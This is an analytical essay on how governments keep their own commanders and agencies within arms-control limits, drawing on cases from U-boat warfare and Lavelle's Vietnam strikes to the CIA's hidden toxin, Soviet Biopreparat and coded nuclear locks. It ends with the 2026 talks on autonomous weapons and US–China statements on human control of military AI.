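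The score makes the theory look stronger than it is, because Legro decided what each theory predicted when he already knew the outcomes. Fear of retaliation also mattered more for gas than he allows. In 1942, for example, British commanders ignored strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China because they thought India was vulnerable. But he makes a good case that an accident's consequences depend on whether the injured side wants to abandon the limit. The twelve bombers over London led to escalation and the gas at Bari did not, even though the gas did far more harm.

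Gas also gave officers fewer chances to make a mistake than submarine warfare did. Several times a week, a submarine captain on patrol had to decide what kind of ship he was looking at. At Bari and Anzio, gas escaped because the enemy hit a stockpile. Jasło is the only case where troops clearly chose to use it.

### Which limits soldiers break

The political scientist James Morrow tested this point on a larger scale. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he reported that states comply least with the rules that individuals have the most opportunity to break. His draft chapters in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), papers from a New York University seminar, describe the data in detail.

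Morrow and his assistants studied the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They judged how well each state followed the rules toward each enemy it fought, on each of several subjects, such as prisoners or gas. They scored the severity and frequency of violations and combined the scores into four levels of compliance. In the 947 cases with evidence, compliance was full in 41%, high in 32% and low in 21%. In the remaining 6%, the state committed serious violations so often that the rule meant nothing.

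The table ranks the subjects by the two enemies' combined score, which runs from 2, if both complied fully, to 8, if both ignored the rule.

| Subject | Who can usually commit a breach | Pairs of enemies | Pairs with any violation | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and germ weapons | Only troops whom headquarters has supplied | 102 | 23% | 2.49 |
| Armistices | Local commanders | 34 | 62% | 3.29 |
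| Bombing from the air | Aircrews | 80 | 75% | 3.39 |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains | 50 | 76% | 3.56 |
| Cultural property | Most soldiers | 33 | 97% | 4.18 |
| Enemy wounded | Most soldiers | 59 | 97% | 4.24 |
| Prisoners of war | Most soldiers | 85 | 93% | 4.64 |
| Civilians | Every armed soldier | 90 | 98% | 5.09 |

The order is much what one would expect from Schelling's argument, with one important qualification. Armies break the rule against killing prisoners far more often than the rule against using gas, although both are equally clear qualitative limits and a soldier who shoots a prisoner usually knows he is breaking the rule. The difference is that the high command controls the supply of gas, whereas every infantryman carries the means to kill a prisoner.

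Part of the gap comes from how Morrow handled missing information. Where he had none about a state's treatment of prisoners, civilians or the wounded, he assumed a few serious violations, since even disciplined armies commit some. If the specialist histories did not mention gas, he assumed nobody had used it. The ranking was nearly the same when he gave more weight to better-documented cases and allowed for other influences, except that conduct at sea moved ahead of bombing. But this analysis still relied on the assumption about gas. The ranking also covers only eight subjects, and he judged the opportunities for individual violations without measuring them separately. Armies may simply have wanted to plunder more than they wanted to use gas.

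Morrow's figures on who was responsible for violations may matter more for arms limits. Among the cases with violations, he attributed 281 to individuals and 281 to decisions by the state. Two-thirds of the individual cases still counted as high compliance, and only four fell to the lowest level, compared with 57 of the state cases. Undisciplined officers and soldiers seldom do enough harm themselves to destroy a limit, and the enemy's response is the greater danger.

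Individual violations can also spread without any government choosing it. In the Pacific war, some Japanese soldiers pretended to surrender and then opened fire. American troops learned to shoot first, which gave Japanese soldiers less reason to surrender. Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, notes that American policy did not encourage this brutality.

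### One breach among four hundred units

Even a very obedient force will probably break a complete ban sooner or later. Suppose that 400 ships, batteries or squadrons are each able to break it, and that each has a 0.1% chance a year of doing so without authority. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one unit breaks the rule in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^400 ≈ 0.33.

| Yearly chance for each unit | At least one breach in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
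|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 86% | 98% |
| 1% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A government with 400 units would need each unit to break the rule only about once in 40,000 years to bring the risk for the whole force down to 1% a year. If each unit breaks it about once in 1,000 years and the enemy has 400 similar units, the chance that at least one side commits a breach in a given year is 55%.

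A ceiling leaves much more room for unauthorised acts than a ban does. If a government keeps its force ten weapons below the limit, breaking it would take eleven unauthorised additions in the same year, which at these odds will practically never happen. A ban leaves no margin, because the first unauthorised shot breaks it. Schelling valued this about a rule of "none" because it makes a breach dramatic, but it also means that one captain can cause a breach by himself.

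The formula treats each unit's risk of a breach as independent, but real units share training, rumours and bad weather. The risk is probably lower than the formula suggests in quiet years and higher in a crisis, when a breach would do most damage.

### Reprisal or patience

Retaliating at once shows that breaches will be punished, but it may punish an accident. Morrow argues that when neither side can be sure what happened, strict tit for tat leads to feuds that nobody wanted. He advises ignoring small violations and punishing large ones more than proportionately, because when violators often escape punishment, it takes a heavier penalty to deter them.

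Suppose a government is initially 90% confident that its enemy intends to keep the limit. An honest enemy has the 400 units described above, while a dishonest one would commit at least three breaches a year. After one breach, the probability that the enemy is dishonest rises from 10% to only 25%, because honest enemies have accidents too. After a second breach in the same year it is 64%, and after a third it is 93%. A government that retaliates after the first breach will usually be punishing an accident, a mistake it would seldom make if it waited for the third.

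An enemy that knows the first two breaches will bring no response can commit two on purpose and call them mistakes. A limit of zero then becomes a limit of two, much as the "whoops" clause excused one or two slight breaches of the 150-kiloton cap each year.

A German naval staff paper of 22 September 1939 suggested that the navy give its "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships in waters where only British vessels sailed. U-boat captains would have to write in their logs that they had mistaken any merchant ship they sank for a warship, as Lemp had said of the *Athenia*. Dönitz testified at Nuremberg that the navy never issued such an order, but one of his biographers thought it dealt with such cases this way anyway.

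States do not seem to wait long in practice. In the IILJ draft, Morrow estimates that once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five in six chance of breaking it within five days. His data cannot show whether the second breach was a reprisal, since the other side may have been planning it anyway, as Churchill perhaps was in August 1940.

### Punishing one's own offenders

James Fearon and David Laitin studied the similar problem of keeping the peace between ethnic groups in 1996. Suppose a member of one group robs a member of another. The victim's group may not know who did it, so it can punish only the robber's group as a whole, and a feud may follow. Under what Fearon and Laitin called in-group policing, the victim's group holds back and the robber's own group punishes him. Morrow, who applies the idea to armies, explains that this works better because the robber's group is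 more likely to know who did it and can punish him personally. In-group policing is also less likely to collapse when there are many accidents.

By punishing an officer, a government can also give the enemy evidence that it did not order the attack. A government that had secretly ordered it would hesitate to court-martial the pilot, because he might produce the order in court and other pilots would be less willing to obey the next one. This works only if the enemy hears of the punishment. Germany sent the crews who bombed London to the infantry but did not tell Britain. It could not have openly punished Lemp for sinking the *Athenia* without admitting that it had lied.

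The United States handled a breach of this sort in public during the Korean War. American pilots had orders not to cross the Soviet border. On 8 October 1950 two F-80 jets set out to attack an airfield at Chongjin, in North Korea. Cloud hid the ground, and the wind was stronger than forecast. The pilots came down through a gap, saw parked fighters marked with red stars and opened fire. They were attacking Sukhaya Rechka, a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok, about 100 kilometres beyond the border. They damaged several aircraft but killed nobody.

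The Soviet government protested the next day, and American diplomats in Moscow at first declined to accept the protest note. Eleven days after the attack, the US government admitted to the United Nations that its pilots had made a navigational error and used poor judgement. It expressed regret and offered to pay for the damage. The Air Force removed the commander of the pilots' group and court-martialled the two pilots, who were acquitted.

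The Soviet Union did not retaliate. Soviet pilots began fighting American aircraft over the Yalu in November, but Stalin had told China in July that he would try to give its troops air cover if they had to fight. The apology and the punishment probably made it easier for him to let the matter drop, though he might have done so anyway because he badly wanted to avoid open war with the United States.

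### General Lavelle's war

General John Lavelle took command of American air operations in Vietnam in the summer of 1971. The United States had stopped its regular bombing of the North in 1968, but its aircraft still flew over it to take photographs. They were allowed to attack air defences only if these fired on them or aimed a radar at them. Officers called such an attack a "protective reaction".

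The rule was qualitative, but whether a strike complied depended on what the enemy had done a few seconds earlier, and usually only the aircrew could say. Between November 1971 and March 1972, Lavelle's aircraft flew about 28 missions on which they attacked missile sites, airfields and other targets without provocation. Crews then reported enemy fire that had not occurred. Lavelle maintained that he had never wanted false reports. He also argued that North Vietnam had linked its radars together, so they were always tracking American aircraft and every mission had already met a hostile reaction.

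The false reports had made headquarters' own records consistent, so the records did not reveal any of this. Lonnie Franks, an intelligence sergeant whose job included recording the invented enemy fire, wrote to his senator about it. The Air Force investigated, relieved Lavelle and announced in April 1972 that he was retiring for personal and health reasons. The real reason came out within weeks, and Congress held hearings. The Senate would not let him retire even as a three-star general, and he left with two stars instead of four. In June Nixon told reporters that the strikes had been unauthorised and that removing Lavelle had been right.

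In 2007 two researchers published White House tapes in which Nixon told Henry Kissinger and the American ambassador in Saigon, on 3 February 1972, that aircraft could attack missile sites without waiting for them to fire. He also said that everyone should keep calling the attacks protective reactions. That June he privately told Kissinger that he felt bad about pushing Lavelle into the strikes and then letting him take the blame. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary at the time, confirmed decades later that he had urged Lavelle in December 1971 to interpret the rules liberally.

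The tapes do not clear Lavelle completely. Some of his strikes came before Nixon's conversation, some hit targets other than missile sites, and nobody has found a written order that passed Nixon's wishes down to him. In 2010, long after Lavelle's death, President Obama nominated him for the return of his four stars. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked about the earlier missions and did not approve the nomination.

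It is hard to say how far Lavelle's breaches were unauthorised. The president privately approved part of what he did, the defence secretary hinted at more, and Lavelle guessed what they wanted. American officials could not agree even afterwards on who had authorised the strikes, so Hanoi could not have worked it out at the time. The case also weakens punishment as a signal, because it shows that governments can punish an officer for doing roughly what they wanted. An enemy who knows this will be less convinced by the next court martial.

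### Captains at sea

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were following each other closely all over the world. Captains cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, and pilots flew low over ships. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing close to the carrier *Essex*. Neither government wanted such an incident to start a battle, but neither could supervise every captain from its capital.

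The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on the prevention of incidents at sea in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The two navies had negotiated most of it themselves. Under the agreement, ships were not to simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing vessels, or to shine searchlights at another ship's bridge. Pilots were not to perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. Violations were easy to recognize, since both a captain and the crew of the other ship could tell whether his guns were pointing at it.

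Soviet negotiators had also wanted fixed distances between ships and between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and the agreement only required ships to keep far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, which was a matter of judgement. The two sides agreed to study fixed distances later but never adopted any. A fixed distance would have been simpler to state, but two captains measuring it in a heavy sea might have disagreed about whether one of them had broken the limit.

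The agreement set up no court or inspectorate. Each side sent its complaints through the other's naval attaché, and once a year admirals from both navies met to review them using charts and photographs. The men who heard a complaint could discipline the captain responsible, which is close to what Fearon and Laitin meant by in-group policing. The meetings were private, so an admiral could admit a fault without embarrassing his government.

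Serious incidents became much less common after 1972. Détente may explain some of the improvement, but the navies kept meeting in the early 1980s, when relations were about as bad as they had been before the agreement. The agreement applied to the high seas, so it did not cover every dispute. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The American ships had orders to assert a right of passage there, and the Soviet captains had orders to push them out.

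## Keeping weapons establishments within treaties in peacetime

In wartime a submarine captain can break a limit in minutes and the enemy soon hears of it, but in peacetime a laboratory can break one for years by keeping a few bottles of a banned substance in a freezer. International law holds a state responsible for its agencies even when they exceed their orders, so a government can be in breach of a treaty without knowing it. A government that cheats can pretend it did not know, so other states have to work out whether the breach was deliberate.

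### Eleven grams in a vault

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and added toxins, the poisons that living things produce, on 14 February 1970. But the CIA kept some shellfish toxin for another five years. Most of the people involved testified about it under oath in 1975, and the Senate published the hearings as the Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976).

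Since 1952 the CIA had been paying the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to develop and store poisons. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about the project. The stock included five grams of shellfish toxin, which the agency had once put on a suicide pin for Gary Powers, the U-2 pilot whom the Soviet Union shot down in 1960.

Nathan Gordon, the head of the CIA's chemistry branch, learned of Nixon's first announcement from a newspaper editorial. After the second, he drafted a memo suggesting that the agency move its stock to a private laboratory. His superior, Sidney Gottlieb, decided to end the project instead, and Gordon went to Fort Detrick and left the stock with the Army. A few days later, an Army official called to ask whether the CIA wanted its shellfish toxin back before the Army listed the stock for destruction. Gordon consulted two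 colleagues and accepted. The delivery also contained more than five grams of the Army's own toxin. All of it went into a locked vault in Washington, and Gordon told none of his superiors.

His reasons were that shellfish toxin is a chemical, not a living organism, that the White House press releases referred to war and military programmes, and that the toxin was very hard to make. According to Time, 100 pounds of shellfish yielded one gram, so the eleven grams in the vault had required about half a tonne.

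Nixon's written order of 20 February had closed Gordon's loophole by covering toxins made by any method, including "by chemical synthesis". But Gordon never saw it. The order was secret, and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, doubted that it had gone further than his deputy, Thomas Karamessines. They agreed the agency had to comply, and Karamessines gave Gottlieb the instruction orally. Gottlieb later reported that he had carried it out. When the senators asked Helms who had told him the toxins were gone, he replied that he had read it in the newspapers, in addition to everything else.

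Gordon testified that he never received such an instruction. But the CIA's inquiry had recorded him as saying that his chief told him to have the agency's materials destroyed, and that he left out the toxin because the CIA already had it. Gottlieb might have settled the matter, but he did not appear at these hearings.

In January 1970 the Defense Department ordered a complete inventory of the biological agents at Fort Detrick, which it later extended to toxins. One of its scientists told the Church Committee that someone had explained the toxin order to the staff. Even so, Army employees gave away more than five grams of the Army's toxin during the inventory.

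The secret came out because the CIA's leaders had been asking their staff since 1973 to report anything questionable. In April 1975 an officer mentioned the Fort Detrick project, and on 20 May searchers found the toxin in a storeroom about eight feet by ten. About 15 people had had access to it over the years. The agency told the White House and Congress, and the hearings followed that September.

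The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 and gave its members nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful uses. The searchers found the toxin before the December deadline, but if nobody had mentioned the project, the United States could have missed that deadline without its president knowing. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told the senators that other governments would probably accept that the leadership had not meant to evade the treaty, but he thought they would be slower to take America's word in future.

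### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet government signed the same convention in April 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons work. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines. Scientists there and in separate military laboratories prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and later emigrated to the United States, estimated that it employed about 30,000 people. He recalled that when he joined, a KGB officer told him that a treaty banned such weapons and that the Americans were breaking it too.

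Alibek therefore knew which rule he was breaking. Schelling expected clear limits to help governments control their subordinates, but here the government had ordered the violation. Moscow's suspicion of the Americans was apparently sincere, and Washington may have encouraged it. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has written that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the American programme was continuing.

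In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole organisation.

The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow in May 1990 about the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to the British ambassador, Rodric Braithwaite, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev replied that the information might be wrong, that Gorbachev might know and not have told him, or that neither of them might know. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum describing part of the programme. So Gorbachev knew something by then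 at the latest, and Alibek claimed that he had approved an expansion plan in 1986. His government kept denying everything. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the programme to President Bush early in 1992. That April he banned the work by decree, and in May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia then declared to the United Nations that its offensive programme had lasted until March 1992. Doubts remained because foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

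The Central Committee, the defence ministry and the KGB all knew of the programme, so this was official deceit. But most Soviet diplomats probably did not know, and those who denied it in Geneva may have been sincere.

### Tanks for the navy

In November 1990, 22 states signed the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited the number of tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. They had exchanged lists of their forces the day before. American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were between 20,000 and 40,000 items too low.

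Most of this gap had a legal explanation. The Soviet army had scrapped, exported or converted thousands of weapons, and had sent many more beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Its tanks in the treaty area had fallen from 41,580 in July 1988 to 20,694. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had told Washington about these movements in October. By January, according to the Federation of American Scientists, American intelligence put the unexplained gap at only 2,000 to 3,000 items.

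The other problem, which was harder to explain away, was that the Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions to the navy, set up a new coastal defence force and given armoured carriers to the missile troops. Soviet diplomats argued that these weapons did not count because the treaty did not cover naval forces. The other 21 signatories replied that it covered every tank in the area that it did not specifically exempt. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) later gave the numbers.

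| Holder | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | none | 1,701 | none |

The 933 tanks amounted to about 7% of the 13,150 that the treaty would let the Soviet Union keep in the area.

Moscow's chief negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, may not have known what the generals were doing. In early October he had told his colleagues informally to expect about 1,600 Soviet sites open to inspection, but the Federation of American Scientists records that the books listed fewer than 1,000. In December the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, refused to count the naval equipment. The American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him that the United States would accept this "over my dead body". The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in February that the White House had decided not to send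 the treaty to the Senate until Moscow complied.

Moscow offered to count half of the disputed weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*. Washington refused because it wanted the Soviet Union to give up its new reading of the treaty altogether. In March, the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, asked Secretary of State James Baker to reconsider. Baker answered, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules."

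In May Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the general staff, to Washington. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* reports that Gorbachev had directly ordered him not to come home without a solution, although Yazov was still firmly opposed. The two sides agreed that the navy could keep its tanks, guns and armoured vehicles if the Soviet Union made equal cuts elsewhere. The missile troops could keep their 1,701 carriers outside the ceiling.

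Each side kept its own interpretation. The American government's legal commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments of the Union*, explains that this was the only way to get a settlement. The text required Moscow to destroy or convert half of 933 tanks within the treaty area. American lawyers pointed out that this came to 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to 467.

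The generals openly listed the transfers in the data books. They could not have kept them up for seven months without some support from Gorbachev, whose diplomats defended the transfers throughout. But a direct order from him produced a settlement within weeks. He had probably tolerated the manoeuvre because he needed the army's support that winter and did not want a quarrel with Yazov, who joined the coup attempt against him in August.

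### Blaming the generals

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty and was too big to hide from American satellites, with a receiver building 270 feet high and 500 feet long. When Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally admitted the violation in October 1989, he blamed the military and said that the political leadership had needed four years to discover the truth.

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) gives good reasons to disbelieve Shevardnadze. The defence ministry and two other bodies had reportedly proposed the Krasnoyarsk site, and the Politburo had approved it. Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum in November 1987 on how to negotiate about the radar. Former Soviet officials later said that the government knew the site was illegal. It chose Krasnoyarsk because building on frozen ground at a legal site in the far north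 would have cost too much, and it expected Washington to dismiss the violation as a technicality.

The size of a violation therefore gives some indication of who ordered it. One telephone call was enough to divert the CIA's toxin, but a huge radar or a network of germ factories needs a budget, which somebody near the top has to approve. A government's behaviour after the discovery can also indicate who was responsible. The CIA's leaders reported the toxin to Congress within weeks, while Moscow defended the radar for six years and its story about tainted meat for thirteen.

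An outsider can still be wrong, especially about small violations. A leader who excuses a violation by saying that the army disobeyed is also admitting that he may not be able to keep the next treaty either.

### Laws against possession

The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to ban, within its own territory, the weapons it has renounced. Britain passed a law in 1974. The United States did not do so until 1990, fifteen years after it ratified the convention, and anyone who makes or keeps a biological weapon there can now go to prison for life. Gordon risked little more than his job in 1970. If such a law had been in force, he would have had good reason to ask a lawyer whether shellfish toxin counted as a chemical.

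A criminal law gives an employee grounds to refuse an order. A government can also prosecute offenders to show other states that it did not approve of the offence, much as it can court-martial a pilot. But prosecutors work for the government, so they are unlikely to charge the managers of a programme it wants, and they may never hear of a secret one.

American prosecutors have mostly used the laws on chemical and biological weapons against private individuals. In one case they charged Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread an irritant on the door and letterbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not meant the chemical weapons law to cover her conduct.

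### Certificates and compliance lawyers

Leonard recommended a written, unclassified order that would go down to the people who handle the material. Each official would sign a certificate saying that he had read it and that, to the best of his knowledge, everyone in his office was obeying it. He had heard that the Army did something similar for the ABM Treaty. Signed certificates would have made it much harder for Helms and Gordon to give such different accounts of the same order.

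The US Defense Department now has review groups for its main arms treaties. Managers whose projects might raise a compliance question must clear them with the department's lawyers and treaty experts before testing or buying anything. This catches honest mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

The reviewers can judge only what other officials show them. Helms did not mention the CIA's stock to the White House group that studied biological weapons in 1969, and said that such groups did not normally hear of secret activities. Reviewers may also be too close to the work. Yeltsin gave the job of overseeing Russia's compliance to General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a veteran of the Soviet chemical weapons programme. In the United States, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. Government lawyers disagreed about whether the convention allowed this, and the project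 went ahead. *The New York Times* revealed it in 2001.

### Destroying stocks and counting them

Destroying a weapon ensures that nobody can misuse it. The staff at Fort Detrick destroyed their agents and then, according to one senator, repeated the procedure three or four times, partly to impress other countries. Compliance is most likely to fail before the destruction, when people who have spent years working on a material are asked to give it up. Colby, the CIA's director in 1975, told the senators that Gordon's group "simply couldn't bear to see the stuff destroyed". Even after the destruction, scientists keep their knowledge, and vaccine laboratories usually keep some of the germs.

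A government that keeps any weapons needs to know where they are. In *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement* (2001), the physicist Richard Garwin argues that if a state does not intend to divert nuclear warheads, its own accounts should reveal when somebody else does. But accounts can fail. In August 2007 an American bomber crew flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear cruise missiles that everyone involved believed to be unarmed, and the Air Force took about 36 hours to notice.

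Garwin would also let a rival check a country's warhead records without seeing all of them. Each unit would list its warheads and their locations every day, and the government would give the other side only a digest of each entry, a short code calculated from its text. The other side could not work out the entry from the digest, but if its inspectors later asked to see the entry, they could recalculate the code and compare the two. Changing even one character of the entry would produce a mismatch, so neither a local commander nor his government could easily alter the records without being detected.

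### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960 American congressmen toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft ready with American nuclear bombs, each guarded by little more than a young American sentry with a rifle. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. Each is a switch inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code, which higher headquarters withholds until the president has authorised use. Later models disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

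A lock of this kind works even against an officer determined to disobey, which no order or law can do. It cannot stop a government from using the weapon or building more. It also depends on people who may find it a nuisance. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had for years set a similar code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines went without such locks for most of the Cold War because the navy feared that a crew might be unable to receive the code.

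### Inspection by the people

Officials, managers and prosecutors all answer to the government, so they are little use if the government itself is cheating. The American industrial engineer Seymour Melman wanted to enlist everyone else to help detect violations. In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), he reasoned that building 200 to 400 long-range missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of work. That would involve so many people that a single defector could reveal the effort.

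Under his plan every citizen would have a legal duty to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect informants and if necessary help them to leave the country. People would report by post, and the inspectors would check for interference by continually mailing themselves test letters from all over the country and noting any that arrived late or opened. His colleague William Evan commissioned opinion polls in six countries.

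| Country | Favoured a duty to report secret weapons | Would report them personally |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 73% | 80% |
| Japan | 80% | 83% |
| West Germany | 86% | 73% |
| France | 74% | 63% |
| India | 71% | 63% |
| Great Britain | 54% | 50% |

Melman recognised that it is easier to be brave in an opinion poll than in practice, but he thought that even half these numbers would be a great help. He doubted the plan would work in the Soviet Union, where people could not safely criticise the government.

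The history of Biopreparat supports his doubt. If 5,000 of its employees understood what their work was for, they had 80,000 person-years between 1973 and 1989 in which to tell the outside world, and Pasechnik was the first senior scientist to do so. At that rate, four people would keep a secret for 20,000 years. The CIA's toxin came to light after five years because the agency's leaders had started asking questions and an employee could answer them without fleeing the country.

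Governments often prosecute people who reveal secret weapons programs. A German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky of treason in 1931 for publishing an article about the country's secret air force. Russian authorities arrested the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in 1992 after he wrote that Moscow was still developing new nerve agents, though prosecutors dropped the case in 1994. Garwin therefore wants treaties to guarantee a right to report as well as a duty, and some proposals for AI companies include similar protection for whistleblowers.

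Somebody also has to act on a report of violations. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, told the German parliament about Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, including its secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues found that the speech had no result. The Allies already knew most of what he said and wanted better relations with Germany. They withdrew their inspectors a month later.

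### Bans and ceilings

Melman assumed that a worker would recognise a violation when he saw one. That is reasonable under a ban on missiles, but not under a ceiling, because any missile he sees may be legal. Criminal laws have the same difficulty. Prosecutors can charge someone with possessing a banned nerve agent, but they could hardly charge a sergeant because his tank was one more than a limit of 13,150 allowed. A legislature could instead make it a crime to falsify the records or to keep a weapon without a tag.

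| Tool | Under a ban | Under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Possession is the offence | Works against false records or untagged weapons |
| Compliance review | Reviewers can judge each project by itself | Reviewers also need the national total |
| Destruction | Leaves no legal stock | Leaves a legal stock in which to hide a surplus |
| Accounting | Any find is a violation | Works, if every unit reports honestly |
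| Coded locks | Keep every weapon locked | Can release some weapons and keep the rest locked |
| Reports by citizens | Any worker may recognise a violation | Only people who know the total can |

Coded locks are the main exception to Schelling's argument that qualitative limits are easier than quantitative ones to enforce on one's own commanders. Some later American locks accept different codes for different groups of weapons, so a president could release exactly ten weapons and keep the rest locked, whatever the generals in charge of them wanted. The enemy would still have no reason to expect the president to stop at ten.

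Bans can also depend on quantities. The Biological Weapons Convention lets its members keep as much of a toxin as peaceful purposes justify. Gordon told the senators that five grams or more was a realistic amount for medical research, although he had done no research with the toxin. If he had sent it openly to a hospital laboratory, someone would have had to decide how much the laboratory could keep.

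## Limits on military AI and the commanders who use it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, and governments disagree about whether any should. A limit on them would be harder to verify than a ban on a toxin, which inspectors can search for, because nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone's software lets it choose its own targets.

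### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and five protocols on particular weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. At the group's March 2026 session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

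The parties met on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Russia argued that those laws already cover autonomous weapons, and that any text must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States also considers existing law sufficient and prefers voluntary guidelines. According to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, while the chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding one. Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave the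 legal status open.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut on the conference's last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed only that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have 2027 and 2028 to do this, and will then recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

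The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers it a defeat. Losing the word "negotiate" probably mattered less than losing "prohibitions and restrictions", since Russia and the United States would have had a veto over the negotiations anyway. Without the latter phrase, the mandate no longer provides for any limit, qualitative or quantitative.

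States that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty and probably wouldn't join this one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two countries' leaders have been more forthcoming about nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

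Neither side gave up much by making the statement. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) noted that nobody thought either country was about to hand such decisions to a machine. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reported that the Biden administration had forbidden the use of AI to bypass its own launch procedures a month earlier, while China had until then resisted making any public declaration. Schelling would still have seen some value in the statement, because each side learned from it what the other expected before either had a reason to do otherwise.

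At Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further, but the only detailed account came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three descriptions of the agreement from a television interview he gave the next day. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

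The first of these rules would cover a single drone attacking a single lorry. The second allows that attack unless somebody considers it major. Under the third, a human could launch an operation and leave every later decision to machines. Only the first sets a qualitative limit, because "major" is a matter of degree and neither government has said where it begins.

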